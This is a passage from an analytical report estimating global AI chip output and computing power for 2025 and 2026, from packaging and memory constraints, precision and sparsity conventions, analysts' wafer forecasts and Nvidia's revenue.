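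The 60% yield is a guess, and Epoch AI's range of 50 to 85% gives 30 to 51 usable dies per wafer. Chan and colleagues' figures for 2026 imply 25 for a B300. Logic wafers are a poor basis for a chip count because estimates of this one input vary so much.

The number of working packages equals the HBM used, minus the HBM lost in failed packages, divided by the amount in each package. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars because memory makers disclose sales rather than gigabytes. Nvidia's HBM use rose from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, which was 69% of the world market. Its chip output grew much less, because a B300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100. When memory supply limits output, switching from standard Blackwells to B300s cuts the number of packages by a third.

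Epoch AI's quarterly figures show that the shortage moved from packaging to memory during 2025. The four large American designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM was below 70% throughout 2024, but reached 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth.

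In 2026 all three inputs were scarce:

- **Packaging:** Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites investors who expected the shortage to halve by the end of the year.
- **Memory:** In April Morgan Stanley named HBM as a key constraint, along with ABF substrates, the boards under the interposers, according to Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026).
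- **Logic:** TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes were also in short supply by September, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*.

Logic became scarce partly because Rubin, the TPU v7 and Trainium3 all use the 3-nanometre process. Chan and colleagues' figures imply that AI chips need about 545,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, gives TSMC's target as 165,000 a month, or 2.0 million a year, so AI chips would take more than a quarter of that. TSMC has since decided to build another 3-nanometre factory, but it will not start production until 2028.

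An estimate based on packaging alone is an upper limit for 2026, because some packaging capacity will go unused if memory or logic wafers run out first.

### What the delays do to a yearly total

Epoch AI's first analysis of chip components assumed that logic dies are made about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. Chips sold in 2025 would then have used logic wafers made between September 2024 and August 2025, and packaging capacity from November 2024 to early November 2025. Epoch AI later cut the logic delay to 10 weeks because it began counting wafers when TSMC finishes and ships them, which is when they appear in TSMC's revenue.

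These delays matter mainly because capacity is growing fast. Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026* puts year-end capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month for 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025, the figures Epoch AI relies on. If capacity grew steadily between the midpoints of these ranges, TSMC could package about 645,000 wafers in calendar 2025. Epoch AI estimates 580,000 to 625,000, or 3 to 10% less, for the period that supplied the year's sales. For logic, a 16-week delay reduces the total from 3.8 million wafers to between 3.2 million and 3.5 million.

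The gap is likely to be larger in 2026. If capacity rises from 70,000 wafers a month to 135,000 over the year, it would total 1.23 million wafers, but the chips sold in 2026 would use only about 1.10 million. Chip sales that year would therefore be about a tenth lower than the year's packaging capacity implies.

### Is packaging an independent check?

Epoch AI derives its wafer figures from its own sales estimates, so multiplying its 377,000 wafers by the number of packages per wafer mostly recovers the original chip count, plus the chips it added for stock. An independent check requires wafer figures from another source.

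JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 187,000. Chan and colleagues give 200,000 for 2024 and 425,000 for 2025. Their 2025 figure is 13% above Epoch AI's, but it includes 35,000 wafers packaged by Amkor, an American company. SemiMedia (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to use Amkor and the Taiwanese packager ASE for products that include ordinary processors and car chips, which Epoch AI does not count. Without Amkor's wafers, the gap shrinks to 3%.

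Morgan Stanley bases its figures on checks with Asian suppliers. Its analysts also know Nvidia's revenue, so their estimates may not be fully independent of that revenue. Still, the close match makes a very large error in Epoch AI's chip prices unlikely. If Nvidia had charged half as much per chip, it would have needed twice as many wafers to earn the same revenue.

The best independent use of the method is in *Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), a commentary in the energy journal *Joule*. Technology companies no longer disclose how much electricity AI uses, so de Vries-Gao needed a chip count to estimate it. The calculation starts with analysts' estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and Nvidia's share of it, which was 44% in 2023 and 48% in 2024. That gives Nvidia about 55,000 wafers in 2023 and 158,000 in 2024.

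De Vries-Gao assigned half of the 2023 wafers to Hopper and half to Ampere, the previous generation. For 2024, 43,000 wafers went to Blackwell and the rest to Hopper. If each wafer held 29 Hoppers and none failed, Nvidia could have made 0.8 million Hoppers in 2023 and 3.3 million in 2024.

Huang's October 2025 sales total can be used to check that result. Adding at least one million Hoppers for China to his four million, and subtracting the roughly half a million sold after January 2025, gives 4.5 million or more. De Vries-Gao's 4.1 million is about 9% lower, which is close for a method that uses no sales data. But the result depends on which analyst's wafer estimate is used. With Morgan Stanley's 200,000 wafers for 2024, the same steps give about 5.4 million Hoppers.

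For Blackwell, de Vries-Gao cut Morgan Stanley's figure of 14 packages per wafer to seven because of early production problems. This gave 301,000 Blackwells, close to the roughly 300,000 that Nvidia sold in the quarter to January 2025. De Vries-Gao could not count TPUs because Google had not published their dimensions, which left 43% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity over the two years without a chip count.

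### Who forecast Nvidia's allocation for 2026?

The most widely repeated figure for 2026 is 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* attributes it to the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, whose report, *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*, cites suppliers of chipmaking equipment. In August 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* quoted the same range from a Chinese site, Mydrivers. These reports probably all go back to one set of supplier interviews, so their agreement adds little evidence for the figure.

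Castellano's *TSMC and advanced packaging surge fueled by NVIDIA* gives a lower forecast, apparently for Nvidia alone. Morgan Stanley published both the lowest and the highest figures, ten months apart.

| Forecaster | Date | Nvidia's CoWoS wafers in 2026 | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, reported by SemiMedia | July 2025 | 595,000 (510,000 at TSMC) | 5.4 million |
| Castellano | Not given | 678,000 | Over 7.4 million |
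| DIGITIMES, reported by Zuhair | December 2025 | 800,000–850,000 | Not given |
| Morgan Stanley (Chan and colleagues) | May 2026 | 875,000 (680,000 at TSMC) | 9.6 million |

TrendForce describes the DIGITIMES range of 800,000 to 850,000 wafers as more than half of TSMC's capacity. If TSMC packaged all of them, Nvidia would have about two-thirds of the company's 1.23 million. Chan and colleagues put Nvidia's wafers at TSMC much lower, at 680,000, with another 165,000 at Amkor and ASE. Those add up to 845,000, so the DIGITIMES range probably includes wafers packaged outside TSMC. In that case, adding the Amkor and ASE wafers to the range would count them twice. The 845,000 is also 30,000 short of the 875,000 that Chan and colleagues give as Nvidia's total, and they do not explain the difference.

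Estimates of TSMC's own capacity have risen too. Nenni's table gave 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for 2026, and DIGITIMES once forecast 88,000 by the end of the year. Chan and colleagues expect 120,000, Zeng gives a target of 125,000, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports an estimate of 130,000. TrendForce's August article gives 130,000 to 140,000. Most of these are year-end rates. Multiplying 135,000 by twelve gives 1.62 million wafers, almost a third more than TSMC can package in 2026 if its capacity starts the year at 70,000 a month and rises steadily.

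TSMC has given only growth rates. It said in 2024 that capacity had more than doubled in a year, and TrendForce's June article reports that TSMC expects capacity to grow by over 80% a year from 2022 to 2027.

### From wafers to chips in 2026

Chan and colleagues divide Nvidia's 875,000 wafers among its products, which makes their forecast the easiest to convert into chips.

| Product | CoWoS wafers | Packages per wafer | AI chips |
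|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 390,000 | 14 | 5.5 million |
| Rubin | 260,000 | 8 | 2.1 million |
| H200 | 75,000 | 27 | 2.0 million |
| Vera processors | 90,000 | 23 | None |
| Spectrum switch chips and Rubin CPX | 60,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Total | 875,000 | | 9.6 million |

Multiplying all 875,000 wafers by 14 gives 12.3 million chips, 28% more than the table. About a sixth of the wafers go to Vera processors, switch chips and Rubin CPX, a Rubin variant for running AI models.

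The 9.6 million figure does not allow for failures or delays. A 98% yield and the eight-week delay reduce it to about 8.4 million chips sold in 2026, which is still more than the estimate from Nvidia's revenue. That estimate is 1.4 million to 1.9 million packages for the October 2026 quarter, an annual rate of 5.6 million to 7.6 million, and Nvidia sold fewer per quarter earlier in 2026.

The H200 row is the most doubtful because it counts two million H200s made in a year when sales to China depended on export licences and Nvidia already had 700,000 in stock. Without the H200s, the estimate falls to 6.7 million, which fits the revenue. The Rubin figure may also be too high, since Nvidia's $20 billion of Rubin sales in the October quarter represent at most about 400,000 packages.

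Between July 2025 and May 2026, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of Nvidia's wafers by 47% and its forecast of chips by 77%, but cut its Rubin forecast from 2.4 million to 2.1 million. Because a wafer holds fewer Rubins than any other Nvidia AI chip in the table, small changes in the product mix have a large effect on the chip count.

### Capacity in 2027

Chan and colleagues expect TSMC to reach 165,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2027, with another 80,000 at other companies. Two months later, Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported "market chatter" that TSMC alone would reach at least 200,000. AsiaAI.FYI reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028.

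TSMC's growth rate supports the higher figures. Chan and colleagues put its capacity at 10,000 wafers a month at the end of 2022. Five years of 80% growth would bring that to 189,000 by the end of 2027, and TSMC said growth would exceed 80%. Equipment could still delay the expansion. Chen reported in July that suppliers were waiting for TSMC to decide who would get its orders, and that delivery took at least seven to nine months.

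Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of CoWoS to fall in 2027 as AMD's use grows (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Yang links the change to demand for processors that support AI agents. Chan and colleagues had already raised AMD's 2026 bookings for Venice, an ordinary server processor, from 30,000 wafers to 50,000. Nvidia could therefore lose packaging share to AMD without losing any of the AI chip market.

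### Does a share of wafers equal a share of output?

Nvidia's share of packaging wafers is a rough guide to its share of the world's AI computing power, if the total includes only wafers used for AI chips. In Chan and colleagues' forecast for 2026, the AI chips they list use 1.17 million of the world's 1.48 million CoWoS wafers. Most of the remaining fifth goes to server processors, networking chips and other products.

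Designers also get different amounts of computing power from a wafer. The next table multiplies packages per wafer by each chip's speed in H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Packages per wafer | H100-equivalents per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v7 | 16 | 37 |
| Nvidia B300 | 14 | 35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 27 | 27 |
| AMD MI300X | 12 | 16 |
| Nvidia H20 | 27 | 4 |

Google and Nvidia get almost the same computing power from a wafer with their newer chips, so their wafers can be compared directly. AMD gets less than half as much with the MI300X. An H20 takes up as much of a wafer as an H200 but adds very little computing power, so wafer counts overstated Nvidia's output while it was making H20s for China.

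In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia used 67% of the CoWoS wafers that went to the four large American designers in 2025 and accounted for 68% of the computing power those four sold in the first nine months of that year. The two shares are close partly because both are calculated from the same sales estimates. Nvidia's share of all CoWoS capacity was lower, at 58.5%, because the total includes 13% that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* cannot assign to any of the four. That 13% could be other designers' chips, idle capacity or errors in the model.

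Morgan Stanley puts Nvidia's share of all CoWoS wafers in 2025 at 62%. That is well below the 77% of AI processor wafers that the bank forecast for Nvidia early that year. Shiller's 80% rests on that forecast.

TSMC's capacity also does not cover most current Chinese production. Chan and colleagues describe the Chinese manufacturer SMIC as the main supplier to China's AI chip designers, and DIGITIMES reports that SJ Semiconductor has packaging orders from Huawei. DIGITIMES expected about 8% of high-end AI chips to use packaging similar to CoWoS in 2025. Huawei's chips provided only about 4% of the computing power sold that year, so leaving them out makes a world total slightly too low.

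Outsourcing is making TSMC's packaging capacity a less complete measure of output, even for American designers. TSMC used to outsource mainly the last step, attaching the interposer to a substrate. According to TrendForce, it now plans to outsource much more of the step before that, attaching the chips to the interposer. Some chip designers also want to send finished logic wafers straight to ASE and its subsidiary SPIL for the whole packaging process. A count of TSMC's own packaging lines would miss those chips.

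The allocations for 2026 suggest that Nvidia's share of output is falling. Chan and colleagues expect Nvidia's CoWoS wafers to double, while those of Broadcom, which makes most of Google's TPUs, more than triple from 85,000 to 290,000. Nvidia would then use 62% of the wafers that go into AI chips, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 67% for 2025. The two figures come from different analysts and cover slightly different sets of designers, but a drop of about five points is consistent with Nvidia's share of computing power falling from 65% to about 60%.

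## How does a chip count become a figure for computing power?

Forecasters multiply the number of chips of each model by that model's peak speed, then add up the results. They weight chips by speed because it varies so much between models. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, can do about 60 times as many 8-bit operations a second as the H20.

Peak speed is a convenient weight for chip counts because specifications or analysts' estimates exist for every major chip. The main argument for it, given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, is that AI chips exist to perform operations, so operations per second is the most useful single measure.

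### Precision

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip can do per second. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that holds its digits. Its precision is the total number of bits in these three parts. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different values, eight bits allow 256, and four bits allow 16.

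Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less memory, so most AI chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but with less accuracy. Epoch AI understands that the major AI labs now widely use 8-bit numbers, both to train models and to run them. Four-bit numbers are so coarse that they need extra correction. In Nvidia's format, each block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor. Nvidia says this often keeps accuracy within about 1% of the 8-bit result.

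A speed therefore means little unless its precision is clear. Nvidia's highest figure for Rubin, 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is about 50 times the H100's 16-bit speed, but it is for 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, Rubin is only four times as fast as an H100. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing precisions like this makes Nvidia's progress look nearly twice as fast as it was.

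### Why vendors' figures are often doubled

Rubin's 50 × 10¹⁵ also assumes sparsity, meaning that many of the numbers being multiplied are zero. Nvidia's hardware can skip those multiplications only if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. The chip then finishes in half the time, and the sparse speed counts the skipped operations as though the chip had done them. A model without that pattern of zeros runs at the dense speed, which is usually half the sparse speed.

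Product tables often list the sparse speed and put the correction in a footnote. An H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) lists 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, with a note that the speed is half that without sparsity. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for its computing cluster, gives a more exact sparse figure of 1.979 × 10¹⁵, so the dense speed is about 0.99 × 10¹⁵.

For newer chips, halving the sparse speed doesn't always give the dense speed. At 4 bits, NVIDIA gives Blackwell Ultra a dense speed of 15 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and a sparse speed of 20 × 10¹⁵. For Rubin, the two speeds are 35 × 10¹⁵ and 50 × 10¹⁵.

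Dense and sparse speeds are also easy to confuse. NVIDIA gives the B200 and B300 the same 8-bit speed, but a table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* makes the B300 look more than twice as fast because it lists a dense speed of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ for the B200 and a sparse speed of 10 × 10¹⁵ for the B300.

### Speeds of the main chips

H100-equivalents compare chips by their dense 8-bit speed. Epoch AI chose the H100 as the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

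| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | Dense 8-bit speed (10¹⁵ operations/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia B200, sold alone | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B200, in a GB200 superchip | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia B300, in a GB300 superchip | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4.0 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
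| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 0.67 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 1.5 | 0.77 |

The speeds for the H20, TPU v7, Trainium2 and Ascend 910C are calculated from Epoch AI's H100-equivalents, assuming that each chip is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8.

The B200 has two rows because Epoch AI found that Blackwells are rated 10% faster in superchips than on their own. Epoch AI uses the higher speed, while Shiller's table uses the lower one. A Blackwell-equivalent is therefore worth 2.27 or 2.53 H100-equivalents, which makes Shiller's five million chips worth 11.4 million or 12.6 million H100-equivalents.

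Epoch AI argues that the choice of precision rarely affects comparisons between chips, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Rubin is an exception because it is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so it counts as 8.8 H100s at 8 bits but 4.0 at 16. The roughly 400,000 Rubins that Nvidia may have sold in the October 2026 quarter would add 3.5 million H100-equivalents to a world total at 8 bits, but 1.6 million at 16. As Rubin replaces Blackwell, forecasters will have to state the precision behind any total in H100-equivalents.

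American export rules use a different measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, uses this unit to compare Nvidia's chips with the export thresholds. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 8 or 16 bits. But a Rubin scores 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8, so its count still depends on which precision is used.

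### From five million chips to 10²² FLOP/s

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller converts the equivalent of five million Blackwells into "something in the ballpark of 1e22 FLOP/s" of new computing power a year. The paper doesn't give the speed per chip behind this figure, so the following is a reconstruction.

The B200's dense 16-bit speed fits well:

5 million × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ = 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s

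The paper's projections to 2050 start from a slightly higher figure, 1.30 × 10²². The same speed produces that too, if the number of chips is the 5.8 million that Shiller's inputs imply:

5.8 million × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ = 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s

Shiller therefore seems to have rounded the chip count to five million in the text but used the unrounded number in the projections. If so, the 14% gap between the two counts does not affect the forecasts.

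The paper's estimate of the limit set by electricity also suggests that Shiller used the dense 16-bit speed. He calculates that 1% of the world's electricity could power chips with a total of about 10²³ FLOP/s, assuming 700 watts for each B100, a slower Blackwell chip. That is enough electricity for 49 million B100s, which would provide 0.9 × 10²³ FLOP/s at their dense 16-bit speed and 1.7 × 10²³ at their sparse speed.

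However, 2.25 × 10¹⁵ does not appear in the paper's table of chip speeds. The table lists the B200's 16-bit speed as 4.5 × 10¹⁵, which is the sparse figure, though the paper doesn't label it as sparse. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives a dense 4-bit speed exactly half the table's, so the table's 4-bit speed is sparse too. Shiller may have halved the 16-bit figure, or used the table's 2.2 × 10¹⁵ for TF32, a more precise format. Apart from rounding, the sparse TF32 speed equals the dense 16-bit speed, so we can't tell from the results which one Shiller used.

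Anyone who multiplies the chip count by a speed straight from the table will get a much larger answer:

| B200 speed | FLOP/s per chip | 5 million chips | 5.8 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit (reconstruction) | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Sparse 16-bit (in the paper's table) | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Sparse 8-bit (in the paper's table) | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |

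The dense 8-bit speed is also 4.5 × 10¹⁵, so the middle row is a reasonable estimate for models that run on 8-bit numbers. Shiller appears to have used the dense 16-bit speed, which is a cautious figure for those models because it is half the dense 8-bit speed. The bottom row is too high for any model without the required pattern of zeros.

### What peak speed leaves out

A chip can calculate only as fast as numbers arrive from its memory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all the model's active weights, the numbers set during training, for each one. If each weight is one byte, the chip does one multiplication and one addition per byte. An H100 can read 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so when serving a single user it would do at most 6.7 × 10¹² operations a second, or 0.3% of its 8-bit peak.

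Serving many users together helps a great deal, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. But it still has to read a separate record of each user's conversation. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the investment firm Wing VC, says that chips can do 200 to 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Based on its specifications, the H100 can do 295 with 16-bit numbers.

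H100-equivalents do not reflect these differences in memory. An H200 counts as one H100 even though it has 76% more memory and reads it 43% faster. Calculation speed has also been growing faster than memory size and speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the dense 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and speed took more than three years to double.

Communication between chips is another limit, because large models have to be split across many chips, which then wait for one another's results. Nvidia's NVLink connection carries 0.9 terabytes a second per Hopper chip, 1.8 per Blackwell and 3 per Rubin, but peak speed doesn't include this improvement.

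Judging by Nvidia's figures for Rubin, peak speed seems to be a better guide to training than to running models. Nvidia projects that training one very large model would take a quarter as many Rubins as GB200s, which is close to what the 3.5-fold difference in dense 8-bit speed would predict. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin systems running AI agents did up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as GB300 systems. Nvidia ran this test itself, and 30 times is the best case, but even a third of that gain would far exceed the difference in peak speed.

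Epoch AI now has a separate measure for running models, an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li (2026) introduced it in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for running AI agents grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

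Direct tests of chips can't easily replace specifications in an estimate of the world's total computing power, partly because the results depend on the model and the software. The tests also often measure something other than speed. For example, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) report in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that the TPU v7 gave up to 50% better performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 on one open model, but that figure reflects prices as well as speed.

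Even well-run chips spend time waiting for data or sitting idle. If five million B200s averaged 40% of their dense 16-bit peak, they would do 4.5 × 10²¹ useful operations a second instead of the peak 1.1 × 10²². Shiller calls full use of the peak unrealistic and accounts for part of the loss when setting the share of computing power that goes to digital minds. A forecaster who uses the 10²² figure without that share has to allow for the loss separately.

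### Chips, H100-equivalents or power?

A plain chip count is best for questions about manufacturing, such as how much packaging or memory a year's output needs. It is also the easiest to check against a company's announcements. But it can substantially understate growth in computing power when customers switch to faster models. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of the TPUs it shipped doubled.

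H100-equivalents are better for comparing companies, countries or years, especially for estimating how much training they could do. For running models, an index like Li's is more suitable if it covers the chips being compared.

Power draw is the right measure for questions about electricity grids and data-centre sites. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their thermal design power, which is roughly the most a chip can draw continuously, and estimates that a whole data centre draws about twice as much as its chips. Shiller's table gives 1,000 watts for each B200, so five million of them would draw 5 gigawatts, and their data centres would draw about 10 gigawatts in total.

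Electrical power is a poor measure of computing power, though, because each generation of chips does more computation with the same electricity. By Epoch AI's rule, a one-gigawatt data centre could run about 0.7 million H100s. With GB200s at 1,200 watts per chip, it would have 1.05 million H100-equivalents. Under Nvidia's plan for Rubin, a 100-megawatt site would hold 40,000 chips, or 3.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at 8-bit precision.

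## What do other estimates give for 2025 and 2026?

The AI chips sold worldwide in 2025 had the computing power of about 13.7 million H100s, or 5.4 million Blackwell-equivalents. Most other estimates for 2025 agree with this figure or come from the same data. For 2026, the total will likely be around 34 million H100-equivalents, or 13 million Blackwell-equivalents.

### The total for 2025

Epoch AI's quarterly sales table gives 9.7 million H100-equivalents for the first nine months of 2025, or 9.2 million with the corrected Trainium2 count. The January 2026 version is incomplete for the last quarter because its Nvidia figures stop on 26 October. *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart from the data-visualisation site Voronoi, gives 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia in that quarter, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. Adding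 these 4.5 million to the corrected count brings the year to 13.7 million. The Amazon figure is far below the 388,000 in Epoch AI's January table, so it already includes the Trainium2 correction.

Epoch AI publishes a 90% range for most chips in each quarter. Adding up the low ends gives 7.5 million H100-equivalents for the first nine months, and adding up the high ends gives 11.1 million. Applying the same percentages to the whole year gives 11 million to 17 million. The true uncertainty is narrower, because some of the errors will cancel. One error probably makes the estimate too low, though. If Nvidia sold as many Blackwells as Huang's October 2025 announcement suggests, the total is closer to 15 million.

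The next table compares estimates made during or after 2025. It converts Blackwells at 2.27 to 2.53 H100-equivalents each.

| Estimate | Date | Method | Scope | Sold in 2025 (H100-equivalents) | All sales to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiller | Late 2025 | Blackwell orders divided by two shares | World | 13.2–14.7 million | Not given |
| Epoch AI, first release | January 2026 | Revenue, prices and analysts' estimates | Five designers; last quarter incomplete | Not given | Over 15 million |
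| Cuofano | April 2026 | Apparently Epoch AI's data | "Major technology players" | Not given | 21.3 million |
| Epoch AI, later estimate | May 2026 | As in January, with updated data | World | Not given | About 20 million |
| Epoch AI's quarterly data plus Voronoi | 2026 | As above | Five designers | 13.7 million | 20.4 million |

Shiller's range uses the 5.8 million chips that his inputs imply instead of his rounded five million. His projections start at 1.30 × 10²² FLOP/s, which is also close to Epoch AI's data. At the H100's dense 16-bit speed, 13.7 million H100-equivalents provide 1.36 × 10²² FLOP/s.

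Epoch AI's January 2026 figure of "more than 15 million" counts every chip in the database since 2022, so it isn't comparable with 2025 sales alone, though the two numbers are similar. About 6.7 million of the 20.4 million H100-equivalents were sold before 2025.

### Which estimates are independent?

Four of the five rows rest on one estimate, Epoch AI's. Voronoi defines an H100-equivalent exactly as Epoch AI does, and its company totals continue Epoch AI's series smoothly. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) starts from 2.5 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024, the sum of Epoch AI's rows at that date. Its total for the end of 2025 is 0.9 million higher than the one above. The Trainium2 correction removed about 0.7 million, so Cuofano may have used data from before the correction.

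Shiller's estimate uses different evidence: Huang's order figure and Morgan Stanley's wafer forecast. But its agreement with Epoch AI's only weakly supports either estimate, because the agreement depends on offsetting errors in Shiller's chip count and shares.

Forecasts based on packaging don't need Nvidia's revenue, but they rely on a small group of bank analysts. Epoch AI checks its wafer figures against those of some of the same analysts, so a mistake in the analysts' supplier interviews could affect both the forecasts and Epoch AI's figures.

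A more independent estimate can be made from memory supply. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents the world's chips could run. To do this, it calculates how many GB300s could be built with the HBM projected to ship from 2025 to 2027.

A rough version of their method works for 2025. Nvidia bought about $24.3 billion of HBM, 69% of the world market, so the whole market was about $35 billion. Epoch AI puts the price of HBM at $10 to $20 a gigabyte. At 288 gigabytes per chip, $35 billion would buy enough memory for 6 million to 12 million GB300s, or 15 million to 31 million H100-equivalents.

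The sales estimate of 13.7 million is just below that range. It should be, because some of the memory went into packages that failed or had not been sold by the end of the year, and because H200s and H20s have more memory relative to their speed than a GB300 does. This check would reveal a sales estimate that was three times too high, but not one that was twice too high, because memory prices are too uncertain.

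### How fast is output growing?

Epoch AI has published three growth rates, which measure different things. The oldest is for the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips, which had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling every ten months. In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales by all the designers it tracks and found that sales had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) gives the newest rate, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 for the computing power sold each quarter, which is lower than the January estimate.

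The ten-month figure is slower mainly because of the years it covers, rather than because it covers only Nvidia. Fitting the same kind of line to Nvidia's sales in Epoch AI's table, from the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, also gives growth of 3.3 times a year. Nvidia's fourth-quarter sales show how much the choice of years matters.

| Fourth quarter | Nvidia's sales (H100-equivalents) | Growth over the year |
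|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 77,000 | |
| 2023 | 450,000 | 5.8-fold |
| 2024 | 1.24 million | 2.8-fold |
| 2025 | 2.96 million | 2.4-fold |

Demand for H100s rose exceptionally fast in 2023, after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put growth across all designers in 2023 at roughly sixfold. The 3.3 figure includes that year, unlike the 2.5 figure. The ten-month figure also includes it, but averages it with several slower earlier years.

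The ten-month figure also measures the stock of chips rather than sales. If sales grew at a constant rate, the stock would eventually grow at that rate too. When sales accelerate, the stock takes time to catch up because it still contains all the older chips. It was catching up in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled while additions to it grew 2.7-fold.

The best of the three rates for projecting production is 2.5. Using 3.3 instead would make a two-year projection 74% higher. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026.

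### A total for 2026

The quickest estimate for 2026 multiplies the 2025 total by the current growth rate:

13.7 million × 2.5 = 34 million H100-equivalents

Nvidia's revenue and its share of the world's computing power can also give an estimate of the same total. The first step is to find Nvidia's compute revenue for the calendar year. Nvidia reported this figure for the quarter to April. For later quarters, the table uses an assumed networking share of 22.5% of data-centre revenue, halfway between the April quarter's 20% and a possible 25%.

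| Period in 2026 | Data-centre revenue for the full quarter | Compute revenue counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 January | $62.3 billion | $14 billion |
| 26 January–26 April | $75.2 billion | $60 billion |
| 27 April–26 July | $89.0 billion | $69 billion |
| 27 July–25 October | $107.6 billion | $83 billion |
| 26 October–31 December | About $121 billion (forecast) | $64 billion |
| Whole year | | $291 billion |

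The last row starts from Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in total revenue and assumes that data centres bring in 93% of it, as they did in the October quarter. Only 67 of that quarter's 98 days fall in 2026. The remaining steps are:

1. *Remove software and cloud services.* If hardware is 97% of compute revenue, chips and servers brought in $282 billion.

2. *Count the Rubins.* Nvidia sold $20 billion of Rubin systems in the October quarter. It has not said how much it expects in the current one, so this calculation assumes $40 billion, of which $27 billion falls in 2026. At $50,000 to $70,000 a package, including networking, the $47 billion total is 0.7 million to 0.95 million Rubins. Each counts as 8.8 H100s at 8-bit precision, so they add 5.9 million to 8.3 million H100-equivalents.

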